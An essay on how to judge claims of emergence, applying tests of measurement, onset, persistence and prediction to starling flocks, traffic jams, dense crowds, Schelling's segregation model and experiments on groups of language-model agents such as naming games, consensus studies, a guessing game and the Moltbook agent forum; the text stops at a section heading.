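Starlings gather at dusk in flocks of hundreds or thousands. The birds in a flock fly in a common direction, which breaks a symmetry because their interactions don't favor any direction over another. When a falcon attacks, the whole flock may turn within a few seconds. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, measured how such a turn spreads.

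They filmed flocks with three cameras at 170 frames a second and reconstructed the path of each bird. For each of 12 turning flocks, they ranked the birds by when they turned. The turn always began with a few birds close to one another. If r birds have turned after a time t, and the flock has ρ birds per cubic metre, the turn has spread over a distance of roughly

x = (r/ρ)^(1/3).

This distance grew at a constant rate of 10 to 20 metres per second, depending on the flock. The last birds turned almost as sharply as the first.

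Neither result fits Vicsek's model or others like it. In these models, a bird adjusts its direction at once to those of its neighbours. Let φ be the angle between a bird's direction and the flock's, and consider a single line of birds. Then

∂φ/∂t = D ∂²φ/∂x²,

where D measures how strongly the birds align. This is the equation for the layers of flowing water in the previous section. A turn would need four times as long to spread twice as far, and it would fade on the way.

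Attanasi and colleagues point out that such a model allows a bird to make a U-turn in a single step. They assumed instead that birds have a kind of inertia, so that the neighbours can change only how sharply a bird is turning. This makes the second rate of change of φ depend on the neighbours:

∂²φ/∂t² = c² ∂²φ/∂x².

The solutions are waves that travel at a constant speed c without fading, like sound.

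The theory has a symmetry because no direction of flight is special. The influence of neighbours can therefore depend only on differences between directions, and if the whole flock turns by the same angle, nothing pushes it back. Combined with inertia, this means that turning is conserved. If the birds in one part of the flock turn more sharply than the rest, the excess has to pass to their neighbours. The same equation describes a wave in superfluid helium, where a similar symmetry is broken. This is a better example of a shared equation than exponential growth, because the theory explains why two different systems share it.

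It also implies that the speed of a turn depends on the flock's polarisation:

c = K·a / √(1 − Φ),

where a is the average distance between nearest neighbours and K is a constant. If two flocks have the same spacing, and Φ is 0.96 in one and 0.99 in the other, a turn should travel twice as fast in the second. In the 12 flocks, this relation accounted for about three quarters of the variation in speed, after allowing for spacing.

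This is a fairly good result on the prediction test. Attanasi and colleagues developed the theory to explain why turns spread steadily and do not fade, so neither fact counts as a prediction. The theory also implied the relation with polarisation, and they had only the constant K to adjust. However, they tested this relation on the same 12 flocks, and they already knew that the speeds differed and that density did not explain why. A test on new flocks would be more convincing.

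A starling flock can persist while the arrangement of birds inside it changes. In *Diffusion of individual birds in starling flocks*, Cavagna, Duarte Queirós and colleagues (2012) tracked birds in six flocks of about 240 to 1,250. In four times the time, a bird typically got 3.3 times as far from its starting position within the flock, compared with twice as far in a random walk. The birds gradually changed neighbours over a few seconds, and Cavagna and colleagues found no sign that they tried to stay with the same ones. Each recording lasted less than five seconds, so the study shows this persistence only over short periods. The mixing may help keep the flock aligned, because it brings birds into contact with others they were not responding to before.

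A critic could say that the wave equation follows from how individual birds behave. *Spatio-temporal correlations in models of collective motion ruled by different dynamical laws* (2016) reports that models in which each bird has this inertia reproduce the data. But nobody has derived the inertia from a bird's body. Attanasi and colleagues say that it cannot be calculated from quantities such as mass, because it also reflects how a bird weighs the risk of a collision against the effort of turning. They had to infer it from how fast turns spread.

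A better objection accepts that the waves exist but holds that other rules may produce them. *Self-reorganization and Information Transfer in Massive Schools of Fish* reports a simulation of 1,000 swimmers in which a turn also spreads at a constant speed. It attributes this to one-sided vision, meaning that a fish can respond to another that does not see it. A constant speed is therefore not enough to show that starlings conserve turning. The link between the waves' speed and the flock's polarisation is better evidence, but it comes from only 12 flocks.

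### Jams without a bottleneck

Drivers tend to blame a jam on an accident or a narrow stretch of road, but jams can form without either. In a model that five Japanese physicists published in 1995, each driver has a preferred speed V, which depends on the gap g to the car in front, and adjusts the actual speed v towards it:

dv/dt = a[V(g) − v].

The number a is large if drivers adjust quickly. Evenly spaced cars could in principle drive on at the same speed for ever. But suppose that one driver brakes slightly. The driver behind takes a moment to slow down, by which time the gap has become too small, and so has to brake harder. On a long road, the disturbance grows as it passes from car to car if

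V′(g) > a/2,

where V′(g) is the increase in preferred speed for each extra metre of gap. If drivers want to go one metre per second faster for each extra metre, V′ is 1 per second. A small disturbance then grows if a is 1 per second, but dies out if a is 3 per second. When cars are far apart, drivers are already going as fast as they want, so V′ is close to zero and there is no jam. Jams therefore start only above a certain density.

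Yuki Sugiyama, one of the five, tested this idea with colleagues in an experiment published in 2008. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long and asked the drivers to keep to about 30 kilometres per hour. The track was uniform, so there was no bottleneck. The cars moved smoothly at first, but small differences in speed grew until several cars had to stop. The jam then travelled backwards around the track at about 20 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed of jams on motorways.

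This case clearly passes the persistence test. The cars drive forwards while the jam moves backwards, so each car joins at the back, waits and leaves at the front. We can estimate the speed of the jam without following any particular car. Suppose each stopped car takes up 7 metres and each driver sets off 1.3 seconds after the one in front. The front of the jam then moves backwards by 7 metres every 1.3 seconds, or about 19 kilometres per hour, regardless of how fast the cars go after leaving it.

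The jam also passes the onset test, because no place on the circle is special but the jam forms at one of them. It does better than the locusts or the starlings on the prediction test. The physicists had published the model 13 years before the experiment, and it predicted that smooth traffic would break down on a road with no obstacles. The jam's speed was a further check, since nobody had set it in advance.

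In the model, any small disturbance is enough to cause a lasting jam if the cars are close together, and a clumsy driver on an emptier track would not cause one. This counts against the possible objection that a clumsy driver caused the jam and so acted as a bottleneck. Experimenters could test the objection by changing the drivers or the number of cars.

The best objection to calling the jam emergent is that it follows from a and V, which describe individual drivers. It may not even be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since we can work out when jams will start with a short calculation, without simulating the cars. This objection is correct, but it rests entirely on the definition of emergence. The jam is still a lasting object with a predictable speed, and it still moves in the opposite direction to every car in it.

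### Rotating crowds

Very dense crowds are rarely observed because it is difficult to collect data from them (*Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, 2025). The San Fermín festival in Pamplona is an exception. More than 5,000 people gather in the same square at the same time every year. The density can reach nine people per square metre in places, but Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* says that nobody has ever reported a serious injury. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the opening ceremony from nearby balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025).

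The crowd slowly became denser during the last hour before the opening. Its behaviour changed sharply at about four people per square metre, when groups of hundreds of people began to drift together in circles, without meaning to, about once every 18 seconds. No music or signal had this rhythm, and it was much slower than any rhythm of the human body. Clockwise and anticlockwise motion were equally common, so neither the square nor a habit of turning to one side explains the direction. The crowd therefore easily passes the measurement and onset tests.

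Gu and colleagues treated the crowd as a single body. Let u be its displacement from its resting place, v its velocity, and p the push that people's feet give it against the ground. Then

dv/dt = −γv + p − ku

dp/dt = −γₚp + βv + R.

In the first equation, friction slows the crowd at a rate γ, while the walls and the people near them press it back like a spring of stiffness k. In the second, the push fades at a rate γₚ but also grows in the direction in which the crowd is already moving, with a strength β. The last term, R, turns the push away from the direction of motion without changing its size. The velocity keeps turning toward the push as the push turns away, so the crowd moves in circles.

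When friction is strong, a small movement dies out if β is less than k + γγₚ and grows into a rotation if β is greater. Gu and colleagues compare this threshold with the critical density in Pamplona. The equations favour neither direction of rotation, and they do not describe how one person responds to another. Gu and colleagues chose the terms based on which ones the symmetries of the crowd allow. They argue that a model of individuals is unnecessary here, just as a model of molecules is unnecessary for describing flowing water.

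The theory also implies that narrower crowds rotate faster. After the opening, security staff divided the crowd, which had been 23.1 metres across, into two parts 10.0 and 9.1 metres across. If the period is proportional to the width, it should have fallen from 18 seconds to between seven and eight, and the measurements agreed with this rule. Videos of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where 21 people died in a crowd of about eight people per square metre, also agreed with it.

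These results are impressive, but the case only partly passes the prediction test. Gu and colleagues had seen the rotation before they wrote the equations, and they say that the measurements guided them. The Duisburg videos show a different crowd, but it had gathered 15 years earlier. Gu and colleagues propose that organisers watch for slow oscillations, which can be detected while people are still moving by less than a body's width. It would be a real prediction if the oscillations appeared at a new event at the expected density and with the period expected from the venue's width. Tordeux (2025) says only that such rotation "could be universal" in the commentary *Crowds start to spin when their densities hit a threshold*.

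Persistence is also doubtful. Within one ceremony, the rotation involves largely the same people, who are too tightly packed to go anywhere else. It does return each year with different people, so it does not depend on who they are. But its direction at any one place changes over time, and Gu and colleagues never saw a long-lived vortex like those that form at heavy-metal concerts.

When they published their theory, no one had derived the rotation from the behaviour of individuals. Less than a year later, *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) described simulated pedestrians whose legs and upper bodies move separately. In one simulation, the pedestrians lost their balance more often than they regained it and moved at only 0.2 metres per second. They soon began to walk in circles together, completing one about every 12 seconds. This result makes it hard to claim that no rule for individuals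 could produce the rotation, though it does not show that people in Pamplona follow the same rules.

The critic therefore has two answers. The first is that the rotation follows from the behaviour of individuals. The simulation gives this some support, but it counts against emergence only if emergence requires that no such derivation exists. The second is that the theory has not yet predicted anything in advance. This answer rests on evidence, and it is the better one because it would worry someone who accepts a weaker definition of emergence.

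### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is probably the most famous example of emergence in the social sciences. In the version that Kuperberg describes, people of two colours live on a grid, each with up to eight neighbours. They are content if at least three eighths of their neighbours share their colour, and otherwise they move.

People start in random locations. At first, about half of a person's neighbours share their colour on average, and 72 per cent of people are content. The others move until nobody wants to, and by then the average share of same-coloured neighbours is over 80 per cent. This happens even though no one in the model wanted it and everyone would have been happy to be in a minority.

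One person's move can lead others to move. Suppose a red person has eight neighbours, three of them red, and is barely content. If one of the red neighbours leaves and the place stays empty, only two of the remaining seven are red, or 29 per cent. The person then moves too, which may make other red neighbours discontented. When these people settle in redder areas, those areas become more attractive to red people and less attractive to others. Kuperberg notes that where the red and black areas end up depends on the starting positions and the order in which people move.

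The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. Landlords who refuse tenants, banks that refuse mortgages and differences in income can all produce a similar pattern, even if nobody minds who lives next door. The final pattern is therefore not enough to identify which causes were at work; that requires evidence about why people moved or where they were prevented from living.

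Schelling's model therefore fails the measurement test as an account of a city, because the 80 per cent figure comes from a computer simulation. The model does break a symmetry, since no part of the grid is inherently red or black, but it cannot show persistence, because everyone stops moving once the pattern is complete. Real neighbourhoods often keep their character while residents come and go, but we know that from observing them, not from the model.

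### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein made a more general argument about such models in 1999. He argued that to explain a social pattern, researchers must specify agents and rules, put the agents in a plausible environment and show that they produce the pattern by themselves.

Epstein also pointed out that running a program is a kind of deduction, because the pattern follows from the rules and the starting state as strictly as a theorem follows from axioms. So if a modeller produces segregation from a few rules, it is not emergent in the British emergentists' sense. He concluded that researchers who use agent-based models to explain things should not describe the results in the language of classical emergentism.

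The argument is sound, but it applies only to the strong sense of "emergence". In Bedau's sense, a pattern can be grown and still be emergent, and growing it may be the only way to derive it. Kuperberg's definition also allows this, since it requires only that the outcome not be easy to derive from the rules.

Epstein accepted that growing a pattern is not enough to explain it, because several sets of rules may grow the same one. For example, Vicsek's particles and locusts both start to march together once they are dense enough, but the particles align with their neighbours and, according to Sayin and colleagues, the locusts do not. It took experiments on individual locusts to discover this, because data about the group, however good, would not have been enough.

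The table applies the four tests to each case and gives the critic's best answer.

| Case | Measurement | Onset | Persistence | Prediction | Critic's best answer | Basis of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locusts on a ring | Yes | Yes, at about 25 per square metre | Not tested | Partly: a threshold, but not its value | The rule behind the prediction seems to be false | Evidence |
| Turning starlings | Yes | Yes, by broken symmetry | Yes, over a few seconds | Mostly, but on the same 12 flocks | Other rules also make turns spread steadily | Evidence |
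| Cars on a circular track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The jam follows from how individuals drive | Definition |
| Crowds in Pamplona | Yes | Yes, at about 4 per square metre | Doubtful | Partly: it fits other crowds, but only in hindsight | The theory has predicted nothing in advance | Evidence |
| Schelling's model | Only in simulation | Yes, by broken symmetry | No | No | Other causes could produce the same map | Evidence |

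## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when someone repeatedly sends it a description of a situation and acts on its replies. Researchers can restart a group of these agents many times, change one line of the instructions, or test a single agent alone. Comparable experiments on flocks of starlings are hard to run. Researchers also want to study the agents themselves, not use them as stand-ins for people, so counting the agents' choices satisfies the measurement test in a way that counting the moves of Schelling's simulated residents does not.

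### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 play a round. Each receives ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five encounters, then picks a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50. The instructions describe a game for two players and do not mention a group, so agents have no incentive to seek agreement across the group.

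Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds of play by the whole group. Llama 3 groups of 200 also reached agreement at about the same speed. Groups of Llama 2 agents took longer. The rate of successful encounters rose in much the same way as in a far simpler computer model, in which agents keep lists of words.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the program makes agents keep only the matching letter after a success, so their using it again is trivial. They also suspect that the models already learned such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this explains why a pair repeats its letter, but not how pairs that started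 with different letters come to share one. If every agent stuck to its first success, the group would stay divided.

The reply is right about this, but switching after a failure is not enough to produce agreement either. Early in a game with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. If an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M and both switch, the number of agents using each letter stays the same. The group can move towards agreement only through exceptions to this pattern and the effects of longer memories.

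Language models depart from the textbook rules in other ways. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a listener sometimes rejects a word that is on its list, or accepts one that is not and replaces its whole list with that word. Agreement may also be less certain when agents meet only a few others. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which gave each of 16 agents three neighbours, lists fragmentation as a possible outcome.

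### Biases and committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that groups can have preferences that single agents seem to lack. They asked agents without memory to choose between Q and M, then ran 40 groups of each model. In another experiment, they started with a group that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The last two columns of the table give the number of these committed agents needed to change the group's letter.

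| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The evidence for a group bias is very strong for the three Llama models. It is weak for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about eight per cent of the time.

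The researchers traced the bias to the way agents respond to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that has played M and then Q, and whose partner chose the other letter both times, chooses M next with a probability of 0.85. If the letters are swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q with the same probability, but the Llama agent does so with a probability of 0.45. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, an agent in its third encounter chooses M 56 per cent of the time, and later encounters reinforce this lead.

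Flint Ashery and colleagues say that one cannot easily deduce the group's bias from isolated agents, but they found its source by testing isolated agents supplied with histories. The bias is therefore emergent only relative to agents without memories. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses agents' responses to histories to simulate large groups. With two letters and a memory of five encounters, only 1,365 histories are possible, so researchers can record a model's response to each and run the simulations from that table without consulting the model again. The paper reports that this closely reproduces the behaviour of live groups.

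The bias also complicates the onset test. The agents' habits favoured M from the start, so when all 40 groups settle on M, they have not chosen between equivalent states. Claude's groups are a better example of symmetry breaking, because some settled on one letter and some on the other.

The committed minorities have a separate threshold, the share of the group they must exceed for everyone to adopt the new letter. Below it, the group stays mixed. Earlier experiments with people had put this threshold at about 25 per cent. Here it ranges from zero, in Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q without any pressure, to 67 per cent, a majority of the group. Some of that range may come from the design. The Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others, their agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and the researchers ran each condition three times instead of ten.

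Some groups of language models have no such threshold. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), as the share of committed agents rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the average opinion of the others shifted smoothly on every model. These agents' opinions could change by degrees, whereas an agent in the naming game must pick one of two letters. The tipping point may therefore depend more on the task than on the models.

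The naming game thus passes the measurement and onset tests. The groups kept their letter for a long time, but no new agents replaced old ones, so persistence remains untested. The results on prediction are mixed. The older theory correctly implied that groups would agree and that minorities could overturn a convention, but wrongly implied that every letter was equally likely to win. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports better success with equations for a group's average behaviour. These equations correctly predict where simulated groups end up above a certain group size, which differs between models.

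### How large a group can agree

Agents in the naming game know only their own encounters, but agents in a study by De Marzo and colleagues saw the whole group's opinions. In the April 2025 version, the researchers ran groups of 50 agents 20 times for each of five models. Groups of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in every run, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents were moving toward agreement but had not reached it after ten rounds.

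These differences reflect the copying strength b, which also fell for most models as the group grew. Larger groups need a higher b to become unanimous. Suppose that all N agents agree. Under the copying rule, an agent that now chooses afresh will dissent with probability

1 − P = 1 / (1 + e²ᵇ) ≈ e⁻²ᵇ.

Over a round of N choices, we can expect about N·e⁻²ᵇ dissenters. This is less than one only if

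b > ½ ln N,

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues define a model's critical group size as the size at which its copying strength falls to this value. They put it at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the line at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. For comparison, they cite a limit of about 200 for informal human groups.

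Groups too large to reach unanimity can still mostly agree. If 1,000 agents copy with a strength of 2, well below the 3.5 required for unanimity, the average opinion settles at 0.96, which means about 98 per cent of the agents hold the same opinion at any moment. That is enough for a useful convention, but not for a decision that requires everyone's consent.

Why b falls with group size is disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to the difficulty of reading a long list. According to its analysis, agents always follow a majority of 75 to 25 per cent, however long the list, but become worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in simple counting tasks between models or list lengths, and concluded that the social setting in the prompt matters. The newer finding also raises a problem for the copying rule,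 which at b = 1 gives an agent a probability of only 0.73 of joining a 75 per cent majority. If agents always join it, a single value of b cannot describe how they respond to both narrow and wide majorities.

The copying strength b also does not fall with group size in every model. In their 2026 study of conformity, De Marzo and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, with three pairs of opinions. Copying strength stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size, while the agents' own leanings became weaker. The 2024 limits are therefore a poor guide to how newer models will behave.

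These experiments pass the measurement and onset tests, although the researchers had to make the options more symmetric. Models prefer some option names to others, especially "yes" to "no", so the researchers used arbitrary letters and kept swapping them at random. Persistence holds in a weak sense. The agents have no memory, so each choice in effect comes from a new agent that has just read the list, and agreement survives because the list records it. On prediction, the theory of magnets correctly describes how slowly the time to agreement grows with group size in GPT-4 Turbo groups of up to 1,000, though the result for 1,000 comes from a single run. The theory does not predict how b depends on group size.

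Agents that discuss a subject in words are harder to predict. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, compared such discussions with a classical model in which each agent repeatedly adopts a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at close to the rate expected from the network of who talks to whom. But the opinion the agents agreed on depended mainly on the subject and the language model's biases, and very little on their initial opinions. *Bayesian Belief Layer* attributes a similar drift to agents misreading one another in a consistent direction. Groups of GPT-5.4 agents ended at 0.50, near the average of their initial opinions, but groups of Llama 4 Scout agents ended at 0.01.

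Agreement is doubtful evidence of emergence, because agents that would each have reached the same opinion alone will also agree in a group. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes measuring the agents' influence on one another directly, by varying a neighbour's stated opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and recording how far an agent's own opinion moves. If the agent's opinion moves three points for every ten-point change in the neighbour's, its "coupling gain" is 0.3. If it does not move at all, any agreement must have another source.

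### Synergy in a guessing game

Some tasks require agents to act differently from one another, so agreement is the wrong thing to measure. Researchers then look for synergy, the information that the parts carry only jointly. The standard example is the exclusive-or. Toss two fair coins, A and B, and let C be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
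| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we know only A, C is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true if we know only B. If we know both, we know C. In terms of mutual information,

I(A; C) = 0, I(B; C) = 0, and I(A and B; C) = 1 bit,

so the whole bit is synergy.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. If the target is 253 and all ten guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Agents that all follow the same strategy can alternate like this forever. To reach the target, some have to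 guess differently from others. For example, seven could guess 25 and three could guess 26.

To measure synergy over time, Riedl compared each round with the next. Let Xₖ be agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target, and V the error of the whole group, each sorted into high and low values. One score is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next).

One measure is positive when the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do in total. Another estimates, for pairs of agents, how much information about their next two guesses is available only from both current guesses together.

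A positive S does not by itself show that agents take account of one another. For example, three agents might each guess high or low, with the group's error being high if at least two guess high. After each round, each agent independently moves against the error with a probability of 0.6. These agents ignore one another, but S is about +0.01 bits. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers S to about −0.14 bits, because the agents then carry much of the same information and the formula subtracts it three times.

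Riedl therefore compared the real scores with scores from shuffled records. Swapping guesses among agents within each round leaves the group's total unchanged but destroys any lasting roles. Reordering the rounds in blocks of two keeps each agent's guesses under its own name but breaks many of the links between consecutive rounds. Because this reordering also disrupts the effect of the feedback, it cannot rule out agents like the three above. A stricter comparison uses artificial agents that each carry out a binary search, always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range and ignoring the other agents.

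The results depend on the measure. On the score S, only 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the five per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence from S comes from combining all 600 groups, which gives a highly significant result. On the measure for pairs of agents, 32 per cent of groups were individually significant. But when Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two and used the binary-search comparison, that measure showed synergy only in groups with one particular prompt.

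The experiment tested three prompts, each on 200 groups. The first explained the game and recommended binary search. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. With the third prompt, agents differed more consistently from one another. The guesses of any three agents typically helped to predict the group's next error only with this prompt, and even then they predicted it hardly any better than the best pair among the three. In the main analysis, fewer of these groups showed significant pairwise synergy (18 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the plain prompt and 44 per cent for personas alone), and they were not significantly more successful at the game.

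The instruction therefore seems to have made the groups more orderly, with more distinct roles, but there is little evidence that it increased synergy. The prompt also requested some of this order by telling agents to consider what roles others were playing and adapt. A comparison of three prompts cannot reveal a threshold, although *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the instruction as a control parameter that moves the group from chaos to stability. Riedl also found no threshold when varying the group size from 3 to 15. The odds of success fell gradually, by about eight per cent for each additional agent.

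Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B groups rarely solved the game, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 groups solved it in 51 to 75 per cent of cases. The combined pairwise measure was significant for all four models, but the combined S was significant only for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned endlessly about feedback that made no sense if the others kept the same guesses, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

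The guessing game clearly passes only one of the four tests, measurement. Agents kept distinct roles during a game, but nobody replaced an agent to see whether its role would survive. Groups with both more synergy and more shared information succeeded more often, but Riedl found this relation in the data after the games and did not predict it for new games.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. Agents post, comment and vote through software, and people are mainly supposed to watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that some observers saw the site as a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. It leaves open whether the activity is a thin imitation of human conversation or a different kind of social behaviour.

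Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Form Without Function*, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Almost 98 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and in 92.5 per cent of communities every topic appeared in roughly equal proportions. They conclude that the social layer "largely fails to emerge".

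*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, sounds more positive. It reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. But it found little real dialogue, and agents' behaviour only weakly matched their stated personas. The two studies are compatible, because members of a community can write in the same style while discussing a wide range of topics and rarely answering one another.

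Agents may share a style for reasons other than interaction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they follow. Agents with the same checklist will behave alike even if they never read one another's posts. Popularity is also hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Agents may have copied one another's votes, or the top posts may have been the ones most agents saw.

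It is also unclear how much of the content agents produced on their own. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the network, notes that there was little or no verification of whether an agent or a person operated an account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study that tries to separate human influence from emergent behaviour, cites a press report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), another researcher, Li, attributes the site's best-known trends, including talk of consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans, to human direction.

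Moltbook only partly passes the measurement test, because researchers have measured the accounts' behaviour precisely but often cannot tell who was responsible for it. For example, a post founding a religion may look exactly the same whether the agent wrote it unprompted or its owner told it to. The reported statistics also do not show a threshold, a community that outlasts its members, or a law that predicted anything in advance.

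## How to judge a claim of emergence among AI agents

Statistics like those from Moltbook are consistent with several explanations. Agents may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they share their training, follow the same instructions or do what their owners tell them. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations. Asking whether anyone expected the behaviour is less useful, although people often use "emergent" to mean little more than "unexpected".

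### The surprise test

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test in 1999 that makes surprise a condition of emergence. Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and robots, and they thought its researchers used the word "emergence" too freely. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

- Design: a designer has described, in one language, how the components interact locally.
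- Observation: an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a different language.
- Surprise: the observer cannot easily see how the design leads to the behaviour, and is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant, a simulated ant that walks on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. After about 10,000 steps of seemingly aimless movement, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends in one direction forever. A robot that seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails the test, because anyone who knows those two rules can see why it ends up following walls.

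The weakness of the test is that its verdict can change while the program stays the same, as Ronald and colleagues' example of simulated birds shows. Each bird stays near its neighbours without crowding them and matches their direction, and together the birds form a flock that parts around obstacles. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence in 1987, when the program was new, but concede that one could now deny it because the technique has become common in computer graphics.

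They could reply that the surprise must last after the observer has thought about the system. Even people who have watched Langton's ant many times find it hard to explain. But then the missing explanation matters rather than the surprise, and Bedau's definition covers missing short cuts without mentioning anyone's reactions. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, also thinks emergence can probably be defined without surprise or an observer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that evolve, defends researchers' reports of their own surprise. But it also calls surprise a feature of "subjective experience", and warns that hindsight makes it hard to appreciate somebody else's.

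Language models make the test even less useful. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied it to a single neural network of the kind that recognises handwriting. They found emergence because an observer who knows every connection in the network still cannot fully explain how it copes with new inputs. By that reasoning, a single language model also passes the test. A group of twenty will then pass even if its members never communicate, because each one already surprises the observer.

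Ronald and colleagues make one suggestion worth keeping, that researchers could write down what they expect before they run the system. Other people can then check whether a prediction failed, which is much easier than checking whether someone was surprised.

### Copies without contact

Copies of one model may all give the same answer because they had the same training, so the obvious control is to run them without contact. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) did this with seven agents and looked for traits such as agreeing, taking the lead and making small talk. At least one trait appeared in 64.3 per cent of messages when the agents worked as a group, compared with 4.2 per cent when each worked alone.

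The paper cites this result as confirmation that the behaviour emerges from interaction. The difference is large, but some of it is inevitable because the control is a lone agent, which has nobody to agree with or lead. A fairer control would have the lone agent read a recorded conversation between other agents. It could agree or disagree with them but could not affect what they said.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, used a more closely matched comparison. They ran groups of eight copies of a Qwen3 model and gave each copy a private brief about how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up the absolute changes in five personality scores and called the total "drift".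 They also had copies write alone for 30 rounds, with as many model calls as the talking copies made. The table shows how much more these copies drifted than copies that had a brief but did nothing with it.

| What the copies did for 30 rounds | Extra drift, community grants | Extra drift, job training |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to one another | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Wrote alone | 0.69 | 0.71 |

About three quarters of the effect therefore appeared without any conversation. The remaining difference, 0.23 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, is small enough to be due to chance. If Zheng and colleagues had compared only the talking copies with the idle ones, they would have had no reason to doubt that conversation caused all of the drift. The paper's title claims more than this result supports. Drift measures only how far each copy moves, so it does not by itself show that copies in the same group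 move together.

Their advice about statistics is still sound. Once agents have talked, they may have affected one another, so a researcher should count a group of ten agents in one conversation as one observation, not ten.

### Prompts, recall and human help

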